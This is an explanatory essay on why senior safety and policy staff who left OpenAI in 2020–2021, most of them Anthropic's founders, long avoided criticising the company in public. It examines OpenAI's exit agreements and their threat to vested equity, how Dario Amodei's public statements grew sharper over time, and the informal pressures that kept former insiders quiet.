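# Why the safety staff who left OpenAI in 2020–2021 stayed silent, and what it cost those overseeing the company

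## Who left OpenAI in 2020–2021 and what they said in public

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Between December 2020 and the spring of 2021, about a dozen of its senior research, safety and policy staff resigned, and most of them founded Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models. Their leader, Dario Amodei, has since said that he could no longer trust the people running OpenAI. Neither he nor the others told the public this when they left. They knew more than anyone else about how OpenAI made its decisions, but for years they said little in public beyond pleasantries.

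### OpenAI's structure in 2020

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

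The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had a duty to put the mission ahead of the investors. In principle, the directors could stop a profitable product because they thought it was dangerous, or dismiss the chief executive because they didn't believe him.

To use those powers well, they had to know what was happening inside the company. Directors of an ordinary company can watch sales and the share price, and shareholders will complain if either looks wrong. No comparable published figure shows how careful an AI lab is or whether its chief executive tells his staff the truth. In 2020, three of OpenAI's leaders (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) sat on the board, and the other directors were outsiders with other work to do. Funders and lawmakers were even further removed from the company, and no American agency had the job of inspecting AI labs. These outsiders were overseers in the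 sense that they had to judge the lab without running it, and they depended heavily on what insiders chose to tell them. Someone who has just resigned from a senior post is an unusually good source, because they have seen the decisions and no longer need the boss's goodwill to keep their job.

### The people who left

| Name | Work at OpenAI | Left | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | December 2020 | Anthropic (chief executive) |
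| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 | Anthropic (president) |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Led research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Engineer, first author of the GPT-3 paper | Around the end of 2020 | Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Researcher on scaling laws, the regular way models improve with more data and computing power | Around the end of 2020 | Anthropic |
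| Jared Kaplan | Physics professor and consultant to OpenAI, first author of its scaling-laws paper | Around the end of 2020 | Anthropic |
| Benjamin Mann | Engineer on GPT-3 | Around the end of 2020 | Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Policy researcher | Early 2021 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Led work on aligning language models with what people want | End of January 2021 | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded |

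Published counts of the departures vary. Big Technology (2025), a technology newsletter, named the two Amodeis, Clark and Olah and added "a handful of others". SmarterX, a consultancy summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article, counted nearly a dozen employees besides the Amodei siblings. The larger figure may include people who followed over the next few months.

Whatever the exact number, the people who left were a large part of the group that had built OpenAI's best-known work. Amodei had led the project to build GPT-3, the 2020 language model from which ChatGPT descends, and according to Big Technology the project used 50 to 60 percent of the company's computing power. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he also credits Christiano as a co-inventor, with him and others, of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model by having people rate its answers.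 Christiano left a few weeks after the Amodeis and, unlike the others who left in 2020–2021, went to a small nonprofit to do theoretical research, so he had no competing product to sell.

### The announcement of 29 December 2020

The public learned of the departures from a short post that OpenAI published between Christmas and New Year. The post, titled an "organizational update" (OpenAI, 2020), opened with the year's achievements and then announced that Dario Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. OpenAI praised his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and said he had always shared its goal of responsible AI. The post named no one else who was leaving, though Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy, was going too.

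OpenAI partly explained the departures by saying that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which they had told the company would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman wished them well and said he looked forward to working with them for years to come.

The first public words from any of the leavers were remarks Amodei had made at an employee meeting earlier that month, which OpenAI selected and published. He thanked Altman and everyone else, and said, "I'm really proud of the work we've done together." He expected OpenAI to do great things, and he described the two groups as sharing one goal, safe AGI for the benefit of humanity.

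Further down, Altman assured readers that the company's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety", had never been stronger. Several of those who left had been running that work and could have confirmed or disputed his claim, but they did not do so publicly.

The parting was rougher than the thanks from Amodei that OpenAI published weeks later suggested. Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people for a book on the race to AGI, described it in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. According to a Chinese-language account of his article, 龙玥's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat at the end of the December staff call, and the screens of seven departing employees went black. OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. The seven had made their own preparations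 in a secret Slack group, where they discussed money, computing power and which researchers to take along, according to another account of the same article, 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026). They called their negotiations with OpenAI "The Divorce". The two sides negotiated over how many employees the seven could take, whether they could keep research materials, and whether each side could speak ill of the other in public afterwards.

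### How the public statements sharpened

What the leavers said afterwards falls on a rough scale:

- **No comment:** the speaker says nothing about OpenAI's conduct.
- **Friendly generality:** the speaker explains or praises without finding fault.
- **General criticism:** the speaker finds fault with the company or its leaders but gives a listener nothing to look up.
- **Specific checkable fact:** the speaker names an event, a decision or a document, so that a director or a reporter could ask for the record and find the claim true or false.

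Harshness has little to do with the grade. Calling someone a liar is general criticism until the speaker identifies the lie.

**December 2020 to 2022.** Amodei's remarks in the announcement were friendly but general. When Christiano introduced his new research centre in April 2021, he mentioned leaving OpenAI but did not criticise it, which amounts to no comment. In March 2022 the Amodei siblings were also friendly but general on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, where they presented Anthropic as a focused research bet by a small group of like-minded people.

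In July 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, an interviewer asked Amodei on stage why he had left. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said that a group inside the company had believed more strongly than most colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power and that they also needed safety work. The members of the group "really trusted each other" and wanted to work together. Fortune's editors introduced the interview as being about his "concerns with OpenAI", but his answer was again friendly and general. He voiced no concerns, unless his remark that most colleagues held these beliefs less strongly counts as a complaint.

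Other people supplied their own explanations for Amodei's departure. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the directors had approached Amodei about succeeding him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. It said Amodei had left OpenAI because the company was commercialising its technology too quickly. That was a common account at the time, and Amodei had not corrected it in any of these interviews.

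In November 2024, a year later, Dario Amodei corrected that account on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said the group had not left over the Microsoft deal and did not dislike commercialisation, which he had taken part in himself. He said the dispute had been about how to do these things. He asked how safety could be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting", and he advised people in his position to build their own vision instead of arguing with someone else's. The most he said about the other side was "You might think they're dishonest. Who knows?" A little later he added, "I don't know how to be any more specific about it than that."

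This barely counts as general criticism, because he put the accusation as a hypothetical and then withdrew half of it. His denial is also hard to assess. In 龙玥's account of the Roose article, Amodei did resent the decision to commercialise OpenAI, and he fought over the terms of Microsoft's investment. Both versions could be true if he objected to how OpenAI commercialised rather than to commercialisation itself. Outsiders cannot tell, because Amodei described no actual decision that he had opposed.

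By March 2025, Amodei had stopped phrasing his criticism as a hypothetical. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that OpenAI had promised to build the technology in the right way, but that his group did not feel its leadership was taking this seriously, for reasons "which I won't get into in detail". He openly criticized the leaders' seriousness in general terms, but did not yet question their honesty.

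In July 2025, four years and seven months after the announcement, Amodei attacked the character of OpenAI's leaders. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he told Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology that he had worked at companies that used a story about doing good to recruit people, and that over the years he came to see that the story "was not sincere". He had not named a company, but when Kantrowitz remarked that he was clearly talking about OpenAI, Amodei did not object. He went on to say that leaders have to be trustworthy, and that if you work for someone who is insincere and "not an honest person", you are "just contributing to something bad".

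He was more specific here than before. He explained that running the GPT-3 project had not been enough because other people decided when to release a model, how to govern the company, how to handle personnel and what to claim in public. A board would want to examine these kinds of decisions, but he named no release he thought premature and no public claim he knew to be untrue. Clark told Big Technology that the group had spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views, which shows how bad things had become but not what any of the arguments was about.

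OpenAI's answer was just as general. A spokesperson told Big Technology that the company's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had since become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". An overseer reading the exchange would have learned little beyond the two companies' dislike of each other. Investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion by then, so an overseer could also easily have attributed the accusation to competition.

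In June 2026, in Bloomberg's extended interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Emily Chang asked Amodei what the issues had been, "beyond the narrative". He gave his harshest answer so far. He said there had been disagreements over safety, but they were not reason enough to leave, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. Being unable to trust someone, and seeing "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty", had made it very hard to stay. He described no specific incidents and finished by saying, "I think that's really all there is to say about it."

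Over five and a half years, Amodei went from thanking Altman to accusing OpenAI's leaders of dishonesty, but he never gave the public an incident it could check in these interviews. Nearly all of the record is his, and most of the other people in the table have left little or no public criticism of OpenAI from these years.

Amodei had written down some of the incidents, and they became public through journalists. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman that drew on years of Amodei's private notes, according to the Generative AI Newsletter. Roose's article followed in September with internal emails and chat logs.

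An episode from Roose's reporting shows how much difference a specific claim makes. In 2017, according to five people with knowledge of the matter, Brockman and Sutskever worked on an idea called the "Countries Plan", under which OpenAI would raise money by auctioning rights to its future AGI among governments, including the American government. That December, Amodei emailed them and other executives to object that the plan would worsen an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. A spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that OpenAI had "briefly considered" becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

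The two sides still disagree about what the plan was, but a director could settle this by asking for the email and related documents. The email was almost nine years old by the time the company had to answer on the point.

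## How OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what former staff could say

Like most technology companies, OpenAI had staff sign a confidentiality agreement when they joined, and a former employee who gave a reporter an email like Amodei's would have broken it. OpenAI also asked people to agree to much less ordinary terms when they left. The public learned of these in May 2024, when Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that former staff had to agree never to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed.

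### The terms of the agreement

Vox published the papers within a week. The main one, "General Release" (OpenAI, 2024), has 25 numbered paragraphs. Because it dates from 2024, people who left in 2020 or 2021 may have signed a somewhat different text.

A general release is a promise not to sue. In OpenAI's release, the employee gave up every claim against the company and its officers, directors and investors over anything that had happened up to the date of the release, including retaliation and whistleblowing claims and claims the employee did not yet know about. The employee could still report OpenAI to a government agency and answer its questions, but waived any money that might result. Whistleblowers later objected to this term in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employers often ask for a release when they pay severance, and a release alone does not restrict what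 people can say. OpenAI put the restrictions on speech in later paragraphs of the same document.

The confidentiality duty covered any private information about OpenAI's business, with examples ranging from trade secrets to "policies", "staffing" and "philosophies". Employees needed written consent from the chief operating officer to reveal any of it, even if it was harmless. A leaver who described the meeting at which managers chose a model's release date would have breached the duty even if the account reflected well on everyone there. Much of this repeated the agreement from the employee's first day, which stayed in force whatever they signed on leaving. The employee also promised to return all documents.

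The non-disparagement clause went further and covered criticism based on public facts. The employee promised to make no disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party about OpenAI or the people connected with it. The promise had no end date, and OpenAI made no similar promise about the employee. The clause also listed defamatory and libellous statements, but the law already punishes harmful falsehoods. The word "disparaging" extended the ban to true statements, and the clause made no exception for them.

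The clause may not have covered all criticism, because it applied to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and a lawyer could argue that sober technical criticism has some other purpose. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, understood her own agreement roughly this way. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post about who might have signed such agreements, she recalled thinking it absurd that OpenAI could sue her for saying something true and reasonable. As far as the public record shows, no court has ruled on the point.

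The same paragraph preserved employees' rights under federal labour law and let them obey a court order or a government demand, as long as they notified OpenAI. It had no exception for conversations with OpenAI's directors, so a former employee who wanted to warn one had to guess whether a director counted as a third party.

Employees also promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, job candidates, suppliers and investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* treats this as a ban on anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, objected that the promise only barred taking those business relationships away from OpenAI. His reading seems more natural, since the list is of people a company does business with. Even so, a former employee who told an investor to stay away, or a candidate not to join, would have been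 taking a risk.

Employees had to keep all of these terms secret "now and forever". They could tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and they were liable if a relative talked. Former employees who turned down an interview therefore could not give the contract as the reason.

Anyone who broke these promises owed OpenAI whatever damages it could prove, with no upper limit. If OpenAI won, it could also recover its legal fees and take back the employee's equity. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, so the public might not have learned of them.

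### The threat to vested equity

In an ordinary severance deal, the employee signs in return for extra pay. OpenAI's release offered no extra pay, and its first paragraph instead let employees who signed keep their vested equity, meaning the share in the company's profits that they had already earned by working there.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitle the holder to a share of future profits. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a holding company behind the units, sets out their rules. A quarter of each grant vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. Anyone who left had 60 days to deliver a signed general release, or they lost all their units, including vested ones, as of the day they left. Staff could find this condition in the paperwork they signed on joining,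 but they had little reason to expect that a "release of claims" would contain a lifelong ban on criticism.

The release had its own, much shorter deadline of seven days, after which the offer lapsed. Vox reviewed emails in which departing staff asked for another week or two to get legal advice. A company representative replied to one email that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Most former employees gave in, but a few held out, including the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

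When one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It had warned that it could cancel his units, but now it told him that people who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". In a tender event, a private company lets staff sell their equity to investors. OpenAI's units do not trade on a stock market, so these sales were practically the only way to turn them into money.

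Under the 2023 contract, OpenAI chose who could sell units, how many and at what price, and nobody could transfer units without its consent. Barnes wrote that OpenAI had not let her donate her units or give them to a colleague. OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time at fair market value, which would end that person's share in later gains. Because it controlled sales, OpenAI could leave a critic with units they could not sell and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

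Business Insider reported that OpenAI paid a base salary of $300,000 and granted units worth around $500,000 a year. Suppose an engineer receives a single grant of $2 million on joining, which vests over four years and keeps the same value, and she resigns after two and a half years. By then 30 of the 48 months have vested, which is $1.25 million, and she has a week to decide whether to sign the exit agreement. The other $750,000 lapses either way. Her salary over the same period came to $750,000 before tax, so the vested units make up five-eighths of everything she has earned.

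| | She signs | She refuses and OpenAI cancels her units | She refuses and OpenAI bars her from selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested units | $1.25 million | Nothing | $1.25 million on paper |
| Most she can raise at the next tender event | $1.25 million, if OpenAI lets her sell them all | Nothing | Nothing |
| May she criticise OpenAI using public facts? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May she reveal what she saw inside? | No | No | No |

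If she refuses, she risks $1.25 million and gains only the right to comment on public information. The confidentiality agreement from her first day applies either way, so she still may not describe what she saw at work, which is what an overseer would most want to hear. Barnes also said in her comment that the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information.

The staff who left in 2020–2021 probably had smaller stakes than this at the time. OpenAI's equity scheme began only in 2019, so someone who left eighteen months after receiving a grant would have owned 37.5 percent of it on the same vesting schedule. Their individual holdings are not public.

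### How many people signed

OpenAI had asked departing staff for these promises since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and over 500 people may have signed. That figure counts former employees who could have signed, not known signatures, and it comes from an incomplete list. OpenAI did not ask everyone. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that he had never signed one, which Piper took as a hint that the company had applied its policy unevenly in some periods.

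The threat to equity applied only to later staff. A person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit, wrote in the comments that they had owned no equity, so their exit agreement contained no such threat. They had still promised not to disparage the company and to keep that promise secret.

Jack Clark and Paul Christiano, two of those who left in 2020–2021, were among the former policy and safety staff asked in the post to say publicly whether they were free to speak.

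### The reversal of May 2024

Altman responded on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

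Four days later, Vox published documents bearing the executives' signatures. Kwon had signed the letter requiring departing staff to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release for the company. The three signatures on the April 2023 equity contract were all Altman's.

Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know", which is somewhat more than they prove. Chief executives sign long contracts drafted by lawyers, and the rule on cancelling units comes about fifty pages into this one. The rule also mentions only a release of claims, so even a careful reader would not have learned from it that OpenAI was banning its former staff from criticising it. But Altman's denial was about the cancellation of equity, which the contract he signed provided for. Either he had not read or had forgotten the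 terms on which his company could take back its employees' pay, or his statement was untrue. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about the contradiction.

On the same day, OpenAI went further than Altman's apology and said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that it stopped each side from criticising the other.

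In the emails that followed, OpenAI made different concessions to different people. It told some that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". It released the person who had worked there in 2017 only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, and that person noticed that the duty of secrecy remained. They asked OpenAI's HR department for permission before telling anyone that they were free to speak. Barnes doubted that her email was legally binding, because the original agreement required both parties to sign any change.

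By early June only five people had publicly reported their release. Piper thought the real number was far higher. About half a dozen former staff she knew from her reporting had told her they had been released. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, she wrote, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

OpenAI was vaguer about sales of equity. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that the company did not expect this to change, but OpenAI had not promised to let its critics sell in every tender event.

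### What Anthropic's founders probably signed

The exception for mutual clauses may have been written with Anthropic's founders in mind. Hilton's "strong guess" was that it covered only the original group that left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Piper wrote that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who left OpenAI in May 2024, had a mutual agreement, and that the Anthropic leadership "likely" did too. Neither claimed to have seen the founders' contracts.

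Later reporting makes their guess more plausible. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article that To Vima republished in 2026, Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations with the group's lawyers. A group with lawyers had a much better chance of changing the standard terms than one engineer with a seven-day deadline. Kevin Roose gives more direct evidence in his account of "The Divorce", where he reports that the talks covered whether each side could speak ill of the other. It's therefore fairly safe to say that the two sides discussed a mutual clause. The terms they settled on are not public, and neither OpenAI nor the founders appear to have publicly confirmed, denied or ended such a clause.

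Amodei's recent behaviour is some evidence that no clause still restrains him. In early 2026 he called OpenAI "mendacious" in a Slack post, according to To Vima. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* that he apologised in March for what he had written about OpenAI's employees. He addressed those words to his own staff, so they show little about what he felt free to say in public. His June interview with Bloomberg is better evidence, because he spoke of dishonesty on the record. A clause like the one in OpenAI's standard release would almost certainly cover that remark. The founders' clause may have expired by then, or been narrower from the start. It may also still be in force, with neither company wanting to sue the other over it.

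If the founders did have a mutual clause, it could explain some of their restraint in the early years. It can't be assumed to explain all of that restraint, because nobody outside knows what it covered or how long it lasted.

No public evidence shows that Christiano took part in the founders' negotiations. Piper guessed that if he and the others in policy posts had ever signed exit agreements, they had been released from them. Christiano had not publicly confirmed this when she wrote.

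### Whether a court would have enforced the standard agreement

Barnes eventually took legal advice and understood from it that her whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. The main weakness was consideration, the requirement that each side of a valid contract give the other something it did not already owe. OpenAI gave departing staff equity they had already earned, so they arguably got nothing in return for their silence.

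OpenAI had a reasonable argument that employees who had not signed a release did not yet have an unconditional right to their units, because the units had carried that condition from the beginning. The argument is strong for the promise not to sue but much weaker for the ban on criticism, because the equity contract required only "a general release of claims", which a lawyer would expect to mean a waiver of lawsuits. The contract did say that the release must be in a form acceptable to OpenAI, but a judge would have to read those words generously to find a lifelong non-disparagement clause in them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Business Insider quoted from Vox's report, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

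California's wage law might also have helped the employee. Employers there may not require workers to sign a release to get wages they are already owed, and a release obtained that way is void. It is less clear whether profit participation units count as wages.

Federal labour law gave some former staff another way to challenge the agreements. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that law, decided *McLaren Macomb*, a case about a Michigan hospital that had furloughed eleven workers. The board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with a broad ban on disparagement or on revealing its terms. In 2020, when most of the Anthropic group left OpenAI, the board had favoured employers much more.

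The law also excludes supervisors and managers. An engineer who supervised no one might have qualified for protection, but the Amodeis, Clark, Christiano and Olah probably did not. The ruling was therefore least likely to help the people who had sat in on the most important decisions.

Since January 2022, California has required exit agreements that restrict speech about the workplace to state that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts there. Employers must also give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer, which OpenAI's seven-day deadline would just meet in most weeks. The 2024 release makes an exception for sexual harassment but lacks the broader statement, which gave departing employees another argument against the clause. That argument would not have helped much with the subjects safety staff cared about, because a chief executive who misleads his colleagues,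 or a company that releases a model before its safety team is ready, may not be breaking any law.

These arguments do little to weaken the ordinary confidentiality duty, which OpenAI kept after 2024 and still enforces. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company fired three researchers around the start of October 2026, alleging that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report problems internally, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private groups.

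### Why a doubtful clause can still deter

An employee who thinks a clause is probably void still has to consider what happens if she is wrong. If the engineer with $1.25 million in vested units had signed, and saw a one-in-ten chance of losing them for criticising OpenAI, her expected loss from speaking would be $125,000, or five months' salary, not counting legal fees and damages. Almost all the benefit of her speaking would go to other people.

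OpenAI could also hurt her without winning in court, by leaving her out of the next tender event. She would then have to start the legal fight herself, against a company with far more money. Because the terms were secret, she could not easily compare notes with former colleagues or find out whether any of them had negotiated better terms. Publicly asking for help with her legal costs would itself have breached the agreement.

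The evidence on how former staff felt about the agreements is thin and mixed. Barnes did not recall the risk of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, and she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. She thought having signed probably did affect her a little, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who kept her word and could be trusted with secrets. Hilton suspected that some people had felt quite constrained while others had not noticed the clause when they signed. He also pointed out that suing a former employee would have made OpenAI look extremely bad.

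These comments come from people who chose to speak once they were free to, so they may understate the fear among those who stayed quiet. The 500 possible signatures don't mean that 500 people had something damaging to say. Most people don't want to criticise a former employer in public anyway, as Hilton also noted.

### Anthropic's own agreements

Anthropic also asked some departing staff to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. This came out in July 2024, after a critic wrote on an online forum that he knew of at least one case. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied for the company that it had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them on 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who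 raised safety concerns.

McCandlish also expressed regret that some of the agreements had been "unclear on this point", meaning whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his agreement was clear and explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered such confidential agreements. Anthropic later released the former employee from the whole clause.

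Anthropic's secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge the company, just as OpenAI's did. They could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or had signed a promise he could not mention.

Anthropic's departing employees were under much less pressure to sign. McCandlish said that the company had never tied these terms to vested equity, and no former employee is known to have contradicted him. Someone who refused lost only a severance payment they had not yet earned. Employers usually offer severance to people they dismiss, not to people who resign, so the clause may have applied to only a small share of those who left, though Anthropic gave no number. In court, however, the payment would have helped Anthropic. Employees had received something new in return for their silence, so the agreement would not have faced the objection about consideration that made OpenAI's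 so doubtful.

Anthropic started removing the terms ten days after Vox published OpenAI's documents. It did not tell the public that it had used them until a critic brought them up a month later.

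## Reasons to stay quiet that no contract imposes

OpenAI began releasing people from its non-disparagement clause in May 2024, but most of them still said nothing in public. Some may have worried about the next tender event, and all of them still owed the company confidentiality. Beth Barnes, who had signed the clause herself, thought it had never been the main obstacle. In her comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI labs with more than a few people they trusted. She blamed confidentiality agreements, labs' informal power over people who deal with them, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners.

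People who stay quiet to keep on good terms with a lab or to look neutral have signed nothing that a lawyer could read, a court could strike down, or a company could release them from. Barnes is a fairly credible witness on this because she runs a group that needs the labs' cooperation and had little to gain by telling them that their critics feel intimidated. But she was describing her own circle and did not say which of these pressures had affected any of the people who left in 2020–2021.

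### Keeping confidences

People who leave a lab usually keep working in the same small field, where they need others to trust them with secrets. An employer who sees an applicant publish an old boss's emails will wonder whether the applicant would do the same to them. Barnes wanted labs to trust her in this way, and her work depended on it. In early 2023, a team she led at Paul Christiano's research centre tested GPT-4 before its release, which required OpenAI to give them access.

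This explains why the people who left did not publish internal documents, but it does much less to explain why they did not comment on public information. A former employee can say that a company's published safety policy is weak, or that it released a product too early, without betraying anyone. Taking a concern to the company's directors, who are entitled to know its secrets, also does little harm to a person's reputation for discretion.

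### Colleagues still inside

Barnes listed several things a lab might do to a critic without going to court. It might be less keen to collaborate on research, enforce its confidentiality policies more strictly, fire the critic's friends or make their lives harder, or lie to other employees about what the critic had done. She did not describe a case in which OpenAI or any other lab had done these things, so her list is better evidence of what a well-placed person feared than of what labs do. Such a fear can still silence a brave person, who may accept the risk for herself but not want to impose it on people who never agreed to it.

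Criticism can also strain friendships. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, publicly attacked Sam Altman's honesty after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. On 21 November Chelsea Voss (2023), an engineer whom Irving had hired to OpenAI's alignment team four years earlier, posted that Altman and Greg Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again". She mentioned Irving only as the man who hired her, but one reader immediately asked whether she thought he was wrong, and another suggested that she was protecting the value of her profit participation units.

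Loyalty to colleagues probably mattered more to Christiano than to Anthropic's founders, who took many of their closest colleagues with them. It should have weakened as more of the old safety staff left OpenAI. Loyalty can also be a reason to speak, because someone who believes that a chief executive is misleading his staff has a reason to warn the friends who still work for him.

### Looking neutral

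Jacob Hilton argued in the same discussion that people in senior AI policy or safety testing jobs have an extra reason not to criticise particular companies, because doing so might make them look partisan. To avoid looking partisan, Barnes made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80 percent of any OpenAI equity she held. In 2023 she sold all of it so that nobody could say it affected her group's work.

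A wish to stay neutral is a good explanation for Christiano's silence in 2024. By then he was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, and if he had called a company's chief executive untrustworthy, the company could have used the remark to dispute his results. But he had left OpenAI three years earlier, so neutrality explains the whole period only if he had wanted to stay neutral since around that time.

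It is also odd for a neutral expert to withhold relevant knowledge. A referee can hold every team to the same standard and still report a foul. Another commenter accepted Hilton's point for ordinary times but replied that such people sometimes have to speak up, and that it then matters a great deal whether they have a hidden incentive not to.

Barnes liked a proposal, which she credited to Christiano, that would let staff correct a company without becoming its public critics. A lab would underline certain promises, such as a commitment to pause development at some level of danger, and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions for everyone to read. Christiano was among the staff who left in 2020–2021, and the proposal suggests that he had thought about how hard it is for insiders to contradict their employer.

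### Hope of cooperation between labs

If AI became dangerous quickly, the leading labs might need to share safety methods, compare test results or slow down together. That would be easier if their leaders were still on good terms. A former employee who expected such cooperation to be needed might reasonably have treated good relations with OpenAI as a safety measure.

Staying quiet may help protect some cooperation between Anthropic and OpenAI. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, noted that both companies had signed voluntary safety commitments and had at times tested each other's models. Writing just after Dario Amodei's angry memo about OpenAI leaked, she doubted that two leaders who got on so badly would still cooperate much on safety.

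However, this is weak evidence about motives. None of the leavers appears to have said publicly that they held back for the sake of future cooperation. Amodei's kind words in December 2020 would fit that motive, but also ordinary politeness. The logic is also flawed, because a pact between labs only works if each believes what the other reports, and Amodei now says that he did not trust OpenAI's leaders. Someone who distrusted them should want outsiders to check the company's claims, and those outsiders would have done it better with his help.

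### A founder's interests and Amodei's principle

Once the leavers had started a rival company, any criticism they made of OpenAI also promoted their own company. Listeners could discount it for that reason, and Altman could answer it, as he did freely when relations broke down in 2026. According to Goldman, Altman called one of Anthropic's Super Bowl campaigns "clearly dishonest", while Amodei's memo described OpenAI's messaging as "safety theater" and many of Altman's statements as lies. The founders also had their own company's secrets to protect. If describing a former employer's internal arguments became normal, Anthropic's former staff could do it too. Anthropic, like OpenAI, for some time asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements.

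But a founder also has commercial reasons to speak, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI for researchers, many of whom care about safety. Amodei got some of the benefit of speaking at little risk. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic's staff all worked towards the same mission, whereas employees at other AI companies, which he did not name, worked against one another. Job candidates could easily guess whom he meant, but OpenAI had no specific claim to deny.

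A founder's interests cannot explain Christiano's silence, since he had no rival product. They also don't fit the timing well, because Amodei's remarks became harsher even as Anthropic became a serious competitor and had more interest in looking fair.

Amodei has explained his reticence as a matter of principle. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said it was "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision, and that people should leave with colleagues they trust and build something better. He expected competitors to copy the result if customers, researchers and the public liked it, and to change their behaviour more than they would have for a subordinate who argued with them. He calls this a "race to the top", in which it does not matter who wins as long as everyone adopts the good practices. His example was Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a set of safety commitments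 tied to how capable its models become. He said that when Anthropic published it, people at other companies pushed their employers to adopt something similar.

Amodei has repeated the principle since. In a podcast interview described in NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI*, he added that people who go their own way answer only for their own mistakes. Business Today (2026) reported that in June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people whose vision they don't share and whom they don't trust. He said the market and "the court of public opinion" would decide between Anthropic and OpenAI.

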